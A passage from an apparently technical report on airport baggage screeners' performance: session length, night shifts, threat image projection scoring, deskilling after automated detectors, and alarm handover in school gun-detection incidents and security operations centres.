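The experiment could easily have missed a small decline. If threats were evenly spread over the images that counted, each screener saw only about 12 threats per 20 minutes in the low-prevalence session. Even with 71 screeners, a fall of two or three percentage points in the hit rate would be hard to tell from chance. The experiment also can't prove that sensitivity was the same at both levels of prevalence, because the researchers estimated the slope for d_a by comparing the two levels. And one threat in eight images is still far more than screeners see at a checkpoint, where a miss also has much worse consequences.

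### Four months in a remote room

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an international airport over 18 weeks. They randomly assigned screeners to either the usual 20-minute sessions or sessions of up to 60 minutes, which screeners could end early if they felt tired. Everyone worked in a remote room near the checkpoint. The analysis covers 22 screeners with long sessions and 19 with the usual ones, who inspected 436,512 images, about 2% of which contained a planted threat.

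In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. The table shows estimates for a typical screener, calculated from the study's odds ratios. "Few" and "many" are one standard deviation below and above the average number of images per minute. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average moment of a decision, probably 5–10 and 30–35 minutes into the session.

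| Images per minute | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Many | 87% | 81% |

The small fall in hit rate with an average number of images was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With many images, misses rose from about 13% to 19%. Only 15% of the images at this airport came under such a high load, so preventing it would have improved the overall hit rate by less than one percentage point.

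Screeners also worked slightly faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as time went on. This fits Rubinstein's idea that they were saving effort and counts against underload theory, which predicts the steepest fall when there is little to do. But the airport's records don't show which rejected bags were harmless, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity. They can't say whether screeners got worse at recognising threats or only became more reluctant to report them.

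Average hit rates were nearly the same, at 85.5% for long sessions and 85.7% for the usual ones. But screeners differed so much from each other that the comparison could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points. Those with long sessions did not report more distress or worry, unlike the screeners who worked without breaks in the simulator. They also felt more engaged, perhaps because they could decide when to stop or because they enjoyed the quiet room.

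### Are 30 to 40 minutes safe?

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies at other airports confirm their results, first in remote rooms and then at the checkpoint. They base this partly on what screeners did and preferred. The long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. In a survey, 15 screeners said that inspecting images became difficult after about 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes would be ideal.

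The 35-minute average is a limited measure of stamina because it depends a lot on how the airport organised the work. Screeners noted a reason for stopping early in 436 of the 1,170 long sessions. They chose to stop in only 129 of these, and the rest ended for external reasons. Preferences also varied widely, and some screeners would probably find even 25 minutes too long.

Letting screeners choose when to stop may not protect the hit rate when the lane is busy. Screeners did not stop significantly earlier when they had more images to inspect, and if anything they carried on longer (p = 0.06). The option to stop may also have made long sessions look safer than they are, because tired screeners could leave, and those still working after 40 minutes may have been the ones who were coping well. An airport that imposed a fixed 40 minutes on everyone would lose the protection of letting tired screeners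 stop early.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) give another reason for caution. They analysed field data on planted threats in sessions of up to 30 minutes. With more than 5.4 images per minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 minutes, so misses more than doubled. With fewer images, the hit rate was stable. CASRA (2018), which appears to describe the same data, puts the start of the decline at ten minutes.

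The limit of 5.4 images per minute was the median at that airport and doesn't apply everywhere. In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners in long sessions inspected about seven images per minute on average, and their hit rate did not fall significantly. Bags, machines and staff differ between airports, so each airport would have to find its own limit.

The gaps between images may matter too. The screeners in long sessions needed an average of 3.6 seconds per image, so at seven images per minute they inspected bags for only about 25 seconds of every minute. An airport that sends images from several lanes to one screener could fill most of those gaps, but the field study doesn't show that screeners could sustain that pace for 40 minutes.

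The evidence supports trials of 30 to 40 minutes in remote rooms with a moderate flow of images, where screeners can stop when they want, but it doesn't support a fixed 40-minute session at a busy lane.

Shorter or more flexible breaks are another option. In a 2019 experiment, *Work design for airport security officers*, Chavaillaz and colleagues combined different break schedules with an adjustable detection aid. Beginners did a simulated screening task for an hour, with either a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, a five-minute break every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. Buser and colleagues report that performance did not differ between the schedules. The researchers concluded that screeners could have more freedom over their breaks, but a one-hour test of beginners is weak evidence about professionals working a full shift.

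### Remote rooms and the checkpoint

Screeners in remote rooms also work away from the noise of announcements and conveyor belts and the sight of impatient passengers queuing. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room. They analysed two years of data from one European airport, where 1,482 screeners worked in both places and judged 642,035 images with planted threats.

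Screeners' hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room than at the lane, where they missed 13.07% of the threats, so working remotely prevented about one miss in eleven. But screeners may simply have been more willing to reject bags when they couldn't see the queue that each rejection would hold up. In the remote room, they reported threats faster and spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images where they missed one, as Latscha and colleagues would expect if screeners were more willing to reject bags. The data contain no false-alarm rates, so the researchers couldn't check this explanation.

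The hit rate declined about as much in the quiet room as in the other location. The study's estimates put the decline at only about half a percentage point between early and late in a session. Individual screeners differed far more. One a standard deviation below average found about 80% of the threats, and one a standard deviation above average found about 92%. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 32* (2024) points to abilities, experience and training as likely reasons. An airport would therefore probably gain more from better selection and training than from a different room or slightly shorter sessions.

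The study can't show whether sessions longer than 25 minutes are safe, because the researchers excluded them. It also used flat images. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues point out in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search* that computed tomography (CT) turns a purely visual search into an interactive one. A session length that works with flat images may therefore not suit CT.

### Night work

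Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners at a European airport to compare shifts with different start times. Night shifts began between midnight and 3 a.m., early morning shifts between 3 and 6 a.m., and standard morning shifts between 6 and 8 a.m.

Hit rates did not differ significantly between the shifts, but false-alarm rates were slightly higher in the night and early morning shifts than in the standard ones. Sensitivity may therefore be a little lower at night, which can't be seen from hit rates alone. An earlier laboratory study by Basner and colleagues, with people who were not screeners, also found more false alarms but no more misses at night.

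Riz à Porta and colleagues found no difference between night shifts and early morning shifts. Someone who starts at 4 a.m. also has to get up in the middle of the night, so an airport that plans rest for its night staff may need to plan it for the early shift too.

The screeners' preferences influenced when they worked. If people who cope badly with nights avoided them, the study would underestimate how much night work harms an average screener. Sessions typically lasted about 20 minutes, so the results don't support longer sessions at night.

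### When the detector does most of the finding

None of these field studies compared sessions with and without a detector, so they provide little evidence of how long screeners keep searching for themselves when software finds most of the threats. A calculation shows why this matters, assuming a screener who inspects seven images per minute, planted explosives again in 2% of the images, and the detector from the section on thresholds that marks 86% of the explosives and 20% of the harmless bags.

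| | How often the screener sees an explosive | Share of images that contain one |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | Every 7 minutes | 1 in 50 |
| Marked images | Every 8 minutes | 1 in 12 |
| Unmarked images | Every 51 minutes | 1 in 281 |

The detector leaves the screener with very few explosives to find alone. Most 20-minute sessions would contain none, even with explosives planted regularly. The low-prevalence experiments suggest that screeners would search unmarked bags for less time and become more reluctant to reject them. A break would not help, because these explosives would be just as rare afterwards.

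Attention may also fade during the session. Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1996 that, within half an hour, people monitoring an automated system got worse at noticing a failure. Rubinstein's theory suggests that busy screeners would look for ways to save effort, and an easy way is to trust the detector when it marks nothing. Buser and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on automation under high load, although Rieger and colleagues found no such effect in beginners under time pressure. But the frames could also save screeners some searching and leave them more energy for the unmarked bags. Nobody has yet tested which effect is stronger in working screeners.

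Alarm-only viewing makes threats less rare among the images screeners see, but it can also lead to a higher load. In the earlier example, each lane produced 54 images an hour, so a screener would need images from about eight lanes to reach seven per minute. Assigning more lanes to each screener saves staff but brings the load closer to the level at which hit rates fell over time. That level may be lower for images with alarms, which probably take longer to judge than ordinary bags.

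An airport that wants longer sessions with a detector should therefore count hits on marked and unmarked threats separately, early and late in the session. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the hit rate from 87% to 82%, it would need about 800 threats in each period. If each period lasts ten minutes, that means about 570 sessions when counting all planted explosives, but about 4,000 when counting only the unmarked ones. The airport could shorten the trial by planting more threats that the detector does not mark.

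## Measuring performance in service and noticing lost skill

To measure hit rates at work, an airport has to plant threats, either as stored images or as real objects that people carry through the checkpoint. Airports used both methods before they had automated detectors for cabin baggage, and adding a detector changes what the scores mean.

### How threat image projection works

Suppose the rucksack on the belt contains a laptop and a hairdryer but no knife. With threat image projection (TIP), the screener may see a knife in it anyway:

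1. The software picks the rucksack at random, at a rate that the airport has set.
2. It selects a threat from a library of stored X-ray images, in this case a folding knife seen at an angle.
3. It merges the knife with the image of the rucksack at a random position and adjusts the colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap it.
4. The screener either presses a button to report a threat or clears the bag.
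5. A message tells the screener that the knife was a projection and whether they found it. After a hit, the screener inspects the rucksack again without the knife. If the screener reports a threat in a bag without a projection, the message says so and a colleague checks the bag.
6. The system stores the response under the screener's personal login.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, in the version that applied in January 2020, prohibits any sign of a projection before the message appears. It also requires systems to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months.

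Another version of TIP shows a complete stored image of a bag that contained a threat. Staff can check these images in advance, remove unrealistic ones, and mix in stored images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. This version works only where screeners can't see the real bags, as in a remote room, because otherwise they would notice the mismatch.

Buser puts the usual rate of projection at about 1–4% of images. At 3%, a screener who inspects seven images per minute sees a projected threat about every five minutes. The projected threats give the airport a record of hits and misses. They also raise prevalence, which counteracts the tendency to miss rare threats, and give screeners feedback they would hardly ever get from real threats.

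### How many projected threats make a reliable score

A screener who finds 85 of 100 projected threats has a hit rate of 85%, but with another 100 threats the same screener might have found 80 or 90. The Wilson score interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying hit rate. If p is the observed hit rate and n the number of threats, the limits of the 95% interval are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

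For a screener who detects 85 of 100 threats, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. For a second screener who detects 17 of 20, which is also 85%, it runs from about 64% to 95%. If the airport requires at least 75%, the first screener is very probably good enough, but 20 threats are too few to judge the second.

Airports also use TIP to compare screeners with each other. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well TIP does this, using about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. From this they calculated the scores' reliability, the share of the variance between screeners' scores that comes from real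 differences rather than chance.

The number of threats needed depended on the half-year:

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Threats per screener, best half-year | Threats per screener, worst half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about individuals, ideally | 357 | 728 |

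About 100 threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. An airport can work out the effect of collecting more data from the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the results well. If r is the present reliability and the airport collects k times as many results, the new reliability is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 100 to 200 threats, for example, raises a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.82.

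Reliable scores matter to screeners because many airports withdraw those who fall below a minimum score until they have had more training and passed a test. In each of the first six half-years, more than 70% of the screeners saw enough threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, but fewer than 20% did in the last half-year.

Reliability fell over the four years because hit rates rose and screeners' scores became more alike. The screeners may have improved or simply learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

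More data also can't show whether a high hit rate comes from sensitivity or a liberal criterion. The airport's system counted how many bags without a projection each screener rejected, but the researchers couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate from this count because many of those bags contained forbidden liquids or electronics that should have been in a separate tray.

### Whether the scores predict real detection

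A reliable TIP score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting artificial images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to bring real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener one standard deviation above average on TIP had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item than an average screener, which would raise a hit rate of 79% to about 85%.

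Threat image projection (TIP) can help to identify stronger and weaker screeners, but a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats. In a comparison at a single airport, whose machines had no automatic explosives detection, the hit rate was higher for projected threats than in covert tests. The TIP scores were based on more than 1,000 projected threats per screener on average, and a score based on 100 would predict covert test results less well. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

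### Artificial-looking images

A threat image projected at a random position can look odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners saw visual faults, called artifacts, in 24% of the images, unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and at least one of these problems in 34%.

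Artifacts included threats that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at a strange angle to everything around them. An unrealistic scenario might be a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Most of the problems occurred when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray. An artifact or unrealistic scenario appeared in 65% of those images, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

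The follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), measured how much artifacts help screeners by having 83 other screeners search the same images in a simulated task. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice this only once they have recognised the threat. The detection rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for threats at a strange angle. About one image in six had this fault, so the researchers estimate that removing it would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

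Simple bags distort the score more than artifacts do. When the researchers left out images of bags with few objects and little dense material, the hit rate fell by about ten percentage points. An attacker would probably choose a full bag, so an airport that wants a realistic score should project more of its threats into complex bags. This would also reduce artifacts, which appeared in 6% of the images with at least medium complexity.

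The estimates come from a statistical model of existing flat images, not from an experiment that added or removed artifacts. CT needs a different method, because screeners can rotate the bag and see whether two objects occupy the same space. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) describes software that separates the empty spaces in a three-dimensional scan from the bag's contents, then searches for a plausible place for the threat.

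### Hits on the wrong object

Threat image projection (TIP) systems usually record that a screener reported a threat, but not where the screener saw it. A screener who misses a projected knife but rejects the bag because a hairdryer looks like a gun still gets credit for the knife.

*Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (2025) gives an idea of how often this happens to beginners. Ten people at the end of their training judged 100 images, 30 of which contained a threat, and marked the object they suspected. Counting rejected images alone would have overstated their hit rates by seven percentage points on average. The score would have been correct for one person and off by 3 to 13 points for the other nine.

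The problem is probably smaller among experienced screeners. A screener who misses 15% of projected threats and rejects 7% of bags for other reasons would have a measured hit rate about one percentage point too high. Even so, the error raises the weakest screeners' scores most, because they miss more threats that can be counted as hits when they reject the bag for another reason.

Eye tracking could in principle show whether the screener looked at the threat. But in a separate test with 30 people, the tracker's estimate of where someone was looking was off by up to 175 pixels on screens 1,600 pixels wide, an error larger than some prohibited items. Having screeners click on the suspect object, as in many of the experiments on detectors, would be simpler, although it would add a little time for every rejected bag.

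### What a detector changes

When screeners work with a detector, a projected threat is realistic only if a frame appears around it as often as the detector would put one around a real threat. If projected explosives never have a frame, screeners could learn that alarms are always false, because every explosive they see is unmarked. If projected explosives always have a frame, screeners could learn that an unmarked bag is safe.

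The best public description of a solution is *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996), which contains no results. It describes a trial planned for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a CT scanner that automatically searched checked baggage for explosives. The manufacturer was to insert stored images of bags together with their alarms, including false alarms, so that a projected image would not always mean a threat.

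There seems to be no public information on whether projected threats carry alarm marks on today's cabin detectors. The published text of the 2020 version of the European rules on TIP doesn't mention these marks and leaves further requirements to a separate decision. An airport should therefore ask the supplier about them before it uses TIP scores to judge how screeners work with a detector.

This is easier with complete stored images, because staff can scan a bag containing a real threat or a suitable imitation, run the detector on the scan, and store the image with a record of whether the detector raised an alarm. When the software instead adds a threat to the image of a passenger's bag, the detector may already have analysed the bag without it. The system would then have to add a frame itself, with a frequency based on the detector's measured hit rate for that threat.

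Screeners in the 1996 plan saw only bags with an alarm, so the hit rate of the whole system was a simple product:

system hit rate = detector's hit rate × share of marked threats that screeners report

At a checkpoint where screeners see every image, the total also includes the unmarked threats that they find themselves, as in the calculation for on-screen alarm resolution. Anna and Carla, in the section on training, had equal totals but different skills, and the same can happen to one group of screeners over time. Suppose that a detector marks 80% of the projected threats:

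| | Marked threats reported | Unmarked threats found | All threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| Second year | 95% | 45% | 85% |

An airport that looked only at the last column would not notice that screeners miss more than half of the unmarked threats in the second year.

Scoring marked and unmarked threats separately takes more data. Of 100 projected threats, 20 would be unmarked. If a screener finds 13 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 43% to 82%. If they later find only 9 of 20, it runs from about 26% to 66%. These intervals overlap so much that the airport couldn't be sure the screener had got worse. Pooling the results of 200 screeners would make the same decline obvious.

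Collecting enough unmarked threats for each person takes a long time. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues saw an average of 345 projected threats in half a year. If a detector marked 86% of them, only about 48 would be unmarked, and it would take roughly a year to reach 100. The airport could reach 100 sooner by projecting more threats that the detector misses, but it would have to weight the two scores by the detector's real hit rate when calculating the total.

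If nearly everyone reports the marked threats, scores on them can also no longer distinguish between screeners, for the same reason that reliability fell at Buser and colleagues' airport. Screeners can also get undeserved credit for a projected threat when a miscue puts the frame elsewhere in the bag. Where every alarmed bag must go to secondary screening, this would happen on every miscued bag unless the screener also has to click on the threat.

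### Covert tests

In a covert test, a real object goes through the scanner. The detector analyses it like anything else in the bag, so the test covers the detector, the screener and the colleague who opens the bag. Covert tests can also include threats hidden on the body, which TIP can't. They are also useful because screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projection.

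A test of an explosives detector needs a dummy bomb made of material that should trigger the alarm. A dummy with realistic wires but the wrong material may look convincing to the screener without triggering the alarm, and the airport would then wrongly blame the detector for the miss.

Governments publish few test results. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Aviation Security* (2000) that screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects in official tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987. It also found that detection fell as the tests became more realistic. More recent American figures mostly come from leaks. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators had brought mock explosives or banned weapons through security in 67 of 70 tests. In 2017, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security released a summary of another round of tests. It described weaknesses in screener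 performance, equipment and procedures but gave no failure rate.

Three detections in 70 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain the 2015 result. But the result applies only to the methods the investigators used. Testers who know the checkpoint's weak points will get through more often than an ordinary passenger with a forgotten knife, and a change from one year to the next may only mean the testers chose harder hiding places. In the airport data from Buser and colleagues, test difficulty affected detection much more than the screener's TIP score did. The leaked figure also doesn't show which failures were the screener's.

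Covert tests are also too rare to be used to judge individual screeners. The screeners in that study had an average of 2.5 tests each over four years. An airport learns more from each test if it records whether the detector alarmed, where the frame was, what the screener did and what the secondary search found. It can then tell whether the detector, the screener or the secondary search missed the object.

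### Losing the ability to search unaided

If software finds most of the threats for several years, screeners may get worse at finding them without it. No published long-term data appear to compare screeners before and after they started working with a detector. The four years of TIP data come from machines without a detector, and the experiments with detectors lasted only hours.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which they search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the video. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without it. The researchers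 compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it.

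Critics doubt that the software caused the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since they were not randomly assigned. The last row of the table supports these doubts. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, examinations with the software should have found at least as many adenomas as unaided ones had before, but they found fewer. Something else may have lowered detection in the second period, although the doctors could also have searched less carefully in all examinations.

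Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in habits is more plausible. Someone used to waiting for a frame may look around less when no frame can appear, and might recover quickly with a reminder or some practice. The study did not test this. The difference matters for an airport because relearning what threats look like takes more training than correcting a careless search.

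The results don't translate directly to baggage screening, because an endoscopist has to steer the camera to bring a growth into view, while an X-ray image shows the screener the whole bag. Still, the study is a good reason for an airport to measure screeners' unaided performance before it installs a detector, because it can't collect that baseline afterwards.

### A monitoring plan

The plan below combines these methods for an airport where screeners see every image. The frequencies are suggestions, since no study has tested a complete plan.

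| Check | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided session in a simulator | Before the detector arrives, then every three months | Hits, false alarms and the place the screener clicked |
| Projected threats | Continuously, with a review every half-year | Separate hit rates for marked and unmarked threats |
| Covert tests | Throughout the year | Detector's alarm, screener's decision and result of the search |
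| Comparison of software versions | Before every update | Threats gained and lost, and false alarms |
| Alarm rate on passengers' bags | Daily for the first weeks after an update | Share of bags with an alarm, by machine and type of alarm |

An unaided session could have 100 images, 20 of them with a threat, and would take about 20 minutes. Many of the threats should be ones that the detector normally finds, because screeners no longer have to find those themselves. Threats are much more common in such a session than at work, so its hit rate can be compared only with hit rates from earlier sessions of the same kind.

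With 200 screeners, each round of sessions would yield 4,000 responses to threats. If the responses are independent, the airport needs about 900 per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80%. It could therefore detect a general decline within three months. One screener would see only 80 threats in a year, so a hit rate of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 91%. The airport can use such a score to offer someone more practice but should be cautious about drawing harsher conclusions from it.

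Each session needs new images, and a harder set would look like lost skill. Cormier and Fobes planned for this by making two sets of images and giving half of the screeners one set first and the rest the other set first. If both groups do worse the second time, a harder second set can't be the reason.

An airport could avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy study by introducing the detector in stages and choosing at random which screeners start with it. All screeners would take the same unaided sessions. If only those with the detector get worse, the detector is the likely cause. If everyone gets worse, the airport should look for another cause, such as heavier traffic or a change in training.

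Switching off the detector at a live lane would also measure unaided performance, but it would put passengers at risk. It is safer to delay the alarm, as described in the section on display design, and record the screener's first decision before the alarm appears, because the detector still checks the bag.

A software update can make the detector miss threats it used to find, even if its overall hit rate improves. Suppose the old version marks 400 of 500 stored threats and the new one marks 410. The new version may have found 35 threats that the old one missed, but missed 25 that the old one found. Those 25 matter because screeners are used to seeing a frame around them. The supplier or the airport should run both versions on the same stored scans and look at every threat that only the old one finds. The scans should also include ordinary passenger bags, to estimate how the number of false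 alarms will change.

After the update, the alarm rate on passengers' bags gives the fastest warning that something is wrong. Nearly all of these alarms are false, so the rate is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 bags and an alarm rate of 9%, the 95% interval is about half a percentage point either way, so a busy airport could notice a rise to 10% within a day or two. To find out whether the detector has begun to miss more threats, the airport needs the stored scans and some covert tests, because the alarm rate can't show this.

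The alarms stored with projected images also go out of date when the detector is updated. If the library still shows a frame around a bomb that the new version no longer marks, TIP measures how screeners work with the old detector. The airport should regenerate these alarms with every update and start a new series of scores for marked and unmarked threats. The unaided sessions can continue unchanged, so they are the best record of screeners' own skill across software versions.

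## Passing alarms to responders: gun-detection cameras and network security centres

At an airport, a doubtful bag goes to secondary screening, and a false alarm usually delays the passenger by a few minutes. A school has no such harmless second check for a student who may be holding a gun. Somebody looks at a few video frames and decides whether to call the police. If they do, the armed officers who go to find the student may never have seen those frames, and they can hurt someone even if there was no gun. A correct judgement helps only if it reaches the officers before they act. The same is true in network security, where the analyst who judges an alert is often not the person who disconnects a server or blocks an account, and doing either needlessly can stop a business from working.

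### How an alarm gets from a camera to the police

Gun-detection software searches the video from ordinary surveillance cameras for objects that look like firearms. An alarm then goes through up to five steps:

1. The software detects an object that resembles a gun and sends images of it to a person.
2. That person verifies the alarm by deciding whether the images show a gun.
3. If they seem to, the system notifies staff at the school and sometimes the police.
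4. Officers respond.
5. If someone finds out that the alarm was false, they cancel it, and the cancellation has to reach the officers before they do any harm.

Vendors organise the second step differently. At ZeroEyes, staff in the company's own operations centre check each image, and their screens stay blank until the software flags something, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image first and pass it to the school's security staff, who decide whether to involve the police.

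The best figures on how much these checks filter out come from Baltimore County, Maryland, where all the public schools use Omnilert. The state's Inspector General for Education found that the company's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts the schools received between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police. Matthews points out that the others weren't all mistakes by the software, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

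The figures also can't show how many real guns the reviewers dismissed. In some experiments, baggage screeners who could clear alarms dismissed about half of the true ones. Camera reviewers see almost nothing but false alarms, so they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Reviewers also sometimes let false alarms through. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes how a middle school locked down after ZeroEyes' software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and the company's human check failed to stop the alarm.

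### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers, one of them holding a bag of crisps, were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home after football practice. The account that follows comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a statement issued with the county police and a councilman. The dispatch time comes from the students' later complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

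| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the school system and the police |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The first human check did not catch the false alarm. Omnilert's monitoring team forwarded the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesperson told The Banner, a local newsroom. In the second check, the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a police department representative who works with schools recognised within two minutes that there was no threat.

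But the principal didn't know this. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The inspector general's report, described by The Banner, explains how the principal could miss the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone doing this on a phone can easily overlook a separate text message with the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

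Under the school system's protocol, the safety department validates or cancels each alert and calls the police if necessary. The principal and other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes" and have no decision to make. The principal bypassed this process by contacting the school's officer, who called the precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. People in the police department had known for a quarter of an hour that there was no gun, yet officers with guns drawn ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the complaint.

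Some of this is disputed. The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. School officials say the principal did not know about the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the official timeline, the complaint and Omnilert's account. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, though the student's family still believes race played a part.

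A better detector might not have raised this alarm. The software had reacted to the position of the student's hand and the angle of the object in it, and the complaint says it gave a 90% probability of a gun. But false alarms are so common that the handover has to work every time. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. If he is right, that is about 4,400 a year, and a handover that failed once in a thousand times would still send armed officers to about four harmless scenes a year. In November 2025, another false alarm disrupted Parkville High School in the same district, according to Hoodline (2025).

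### Antioch High School, January 2025

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots within 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection software was running but gave no alarm for his pistol.

Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that a district spokesperson attributed the miss to the shooter's position relative to the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible. A year later the company told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". It now recommends switching the software on for every eligible camera. These statements leave open whether a camera without the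 software had a view of the gun. If one did, the school needed wider software coverage more than better recognition.

The system did detect the guns of the police officers who came to the school, according to the district spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo. This shows that the software could recognise at least some guns on some of the cameras, but not that it would have recognised this pistol. An injured student sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has ruled on the claim.

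Unlike the Kenwood case, which tested every step after an alarm, the Antioch case involved no alarm for anyone to verify or pass on. It does show that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no gun is present. An X-ray detector analyses every bag that goes through the scanner, whereas a camera can miss a gun because it is under a jacket. A school that relaxed its other checks because the cameras raised no alarms would be relying on a system that covers only guns in plain view.

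An alarm would probably have come too late anyway. In Musa's report for CNN, Omnilert's chief executive said that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon. If the software had detected the pistol at the first shot, the response could have begun at about the time the shooting ended. Officers would then have needed time to arrive, and even at Kenwood the first one took about two minutes after the dispatch. Cameras can only help prevent shots if the gun is visible well before the shooting starts. The Nashville district argues that this would have been the case at the city's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker walked through the halls with a weapon in view. That is plausible, but Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented a school shooting.

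### Alert triage in a network security centre

Companies and public bodies watch their computers from a security operations centre, or SOC. Software on laptops, mail servers and networks raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. An analyst triages the alert by gathering evidence and then either closing it or escalating it to a more experienced colleague, who may investigate further or disconnect the machine.

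A network security alert can be unnecessary even when the software has made no mistake. Suppose an administrator who is on call while travelling logs in at three in the morning from a hotel abroad. The alert describes the login correctly, but there is no attack. A gun at a checkpoint is prohibited whoever packed it, whereas the same login can be a break-in or routine work depending on who is behind it. Analysts therefore need local knowledge as well as technical skill, but they can often look up more evidence before anyone acts. People checking a camera alarm have little time to do that.

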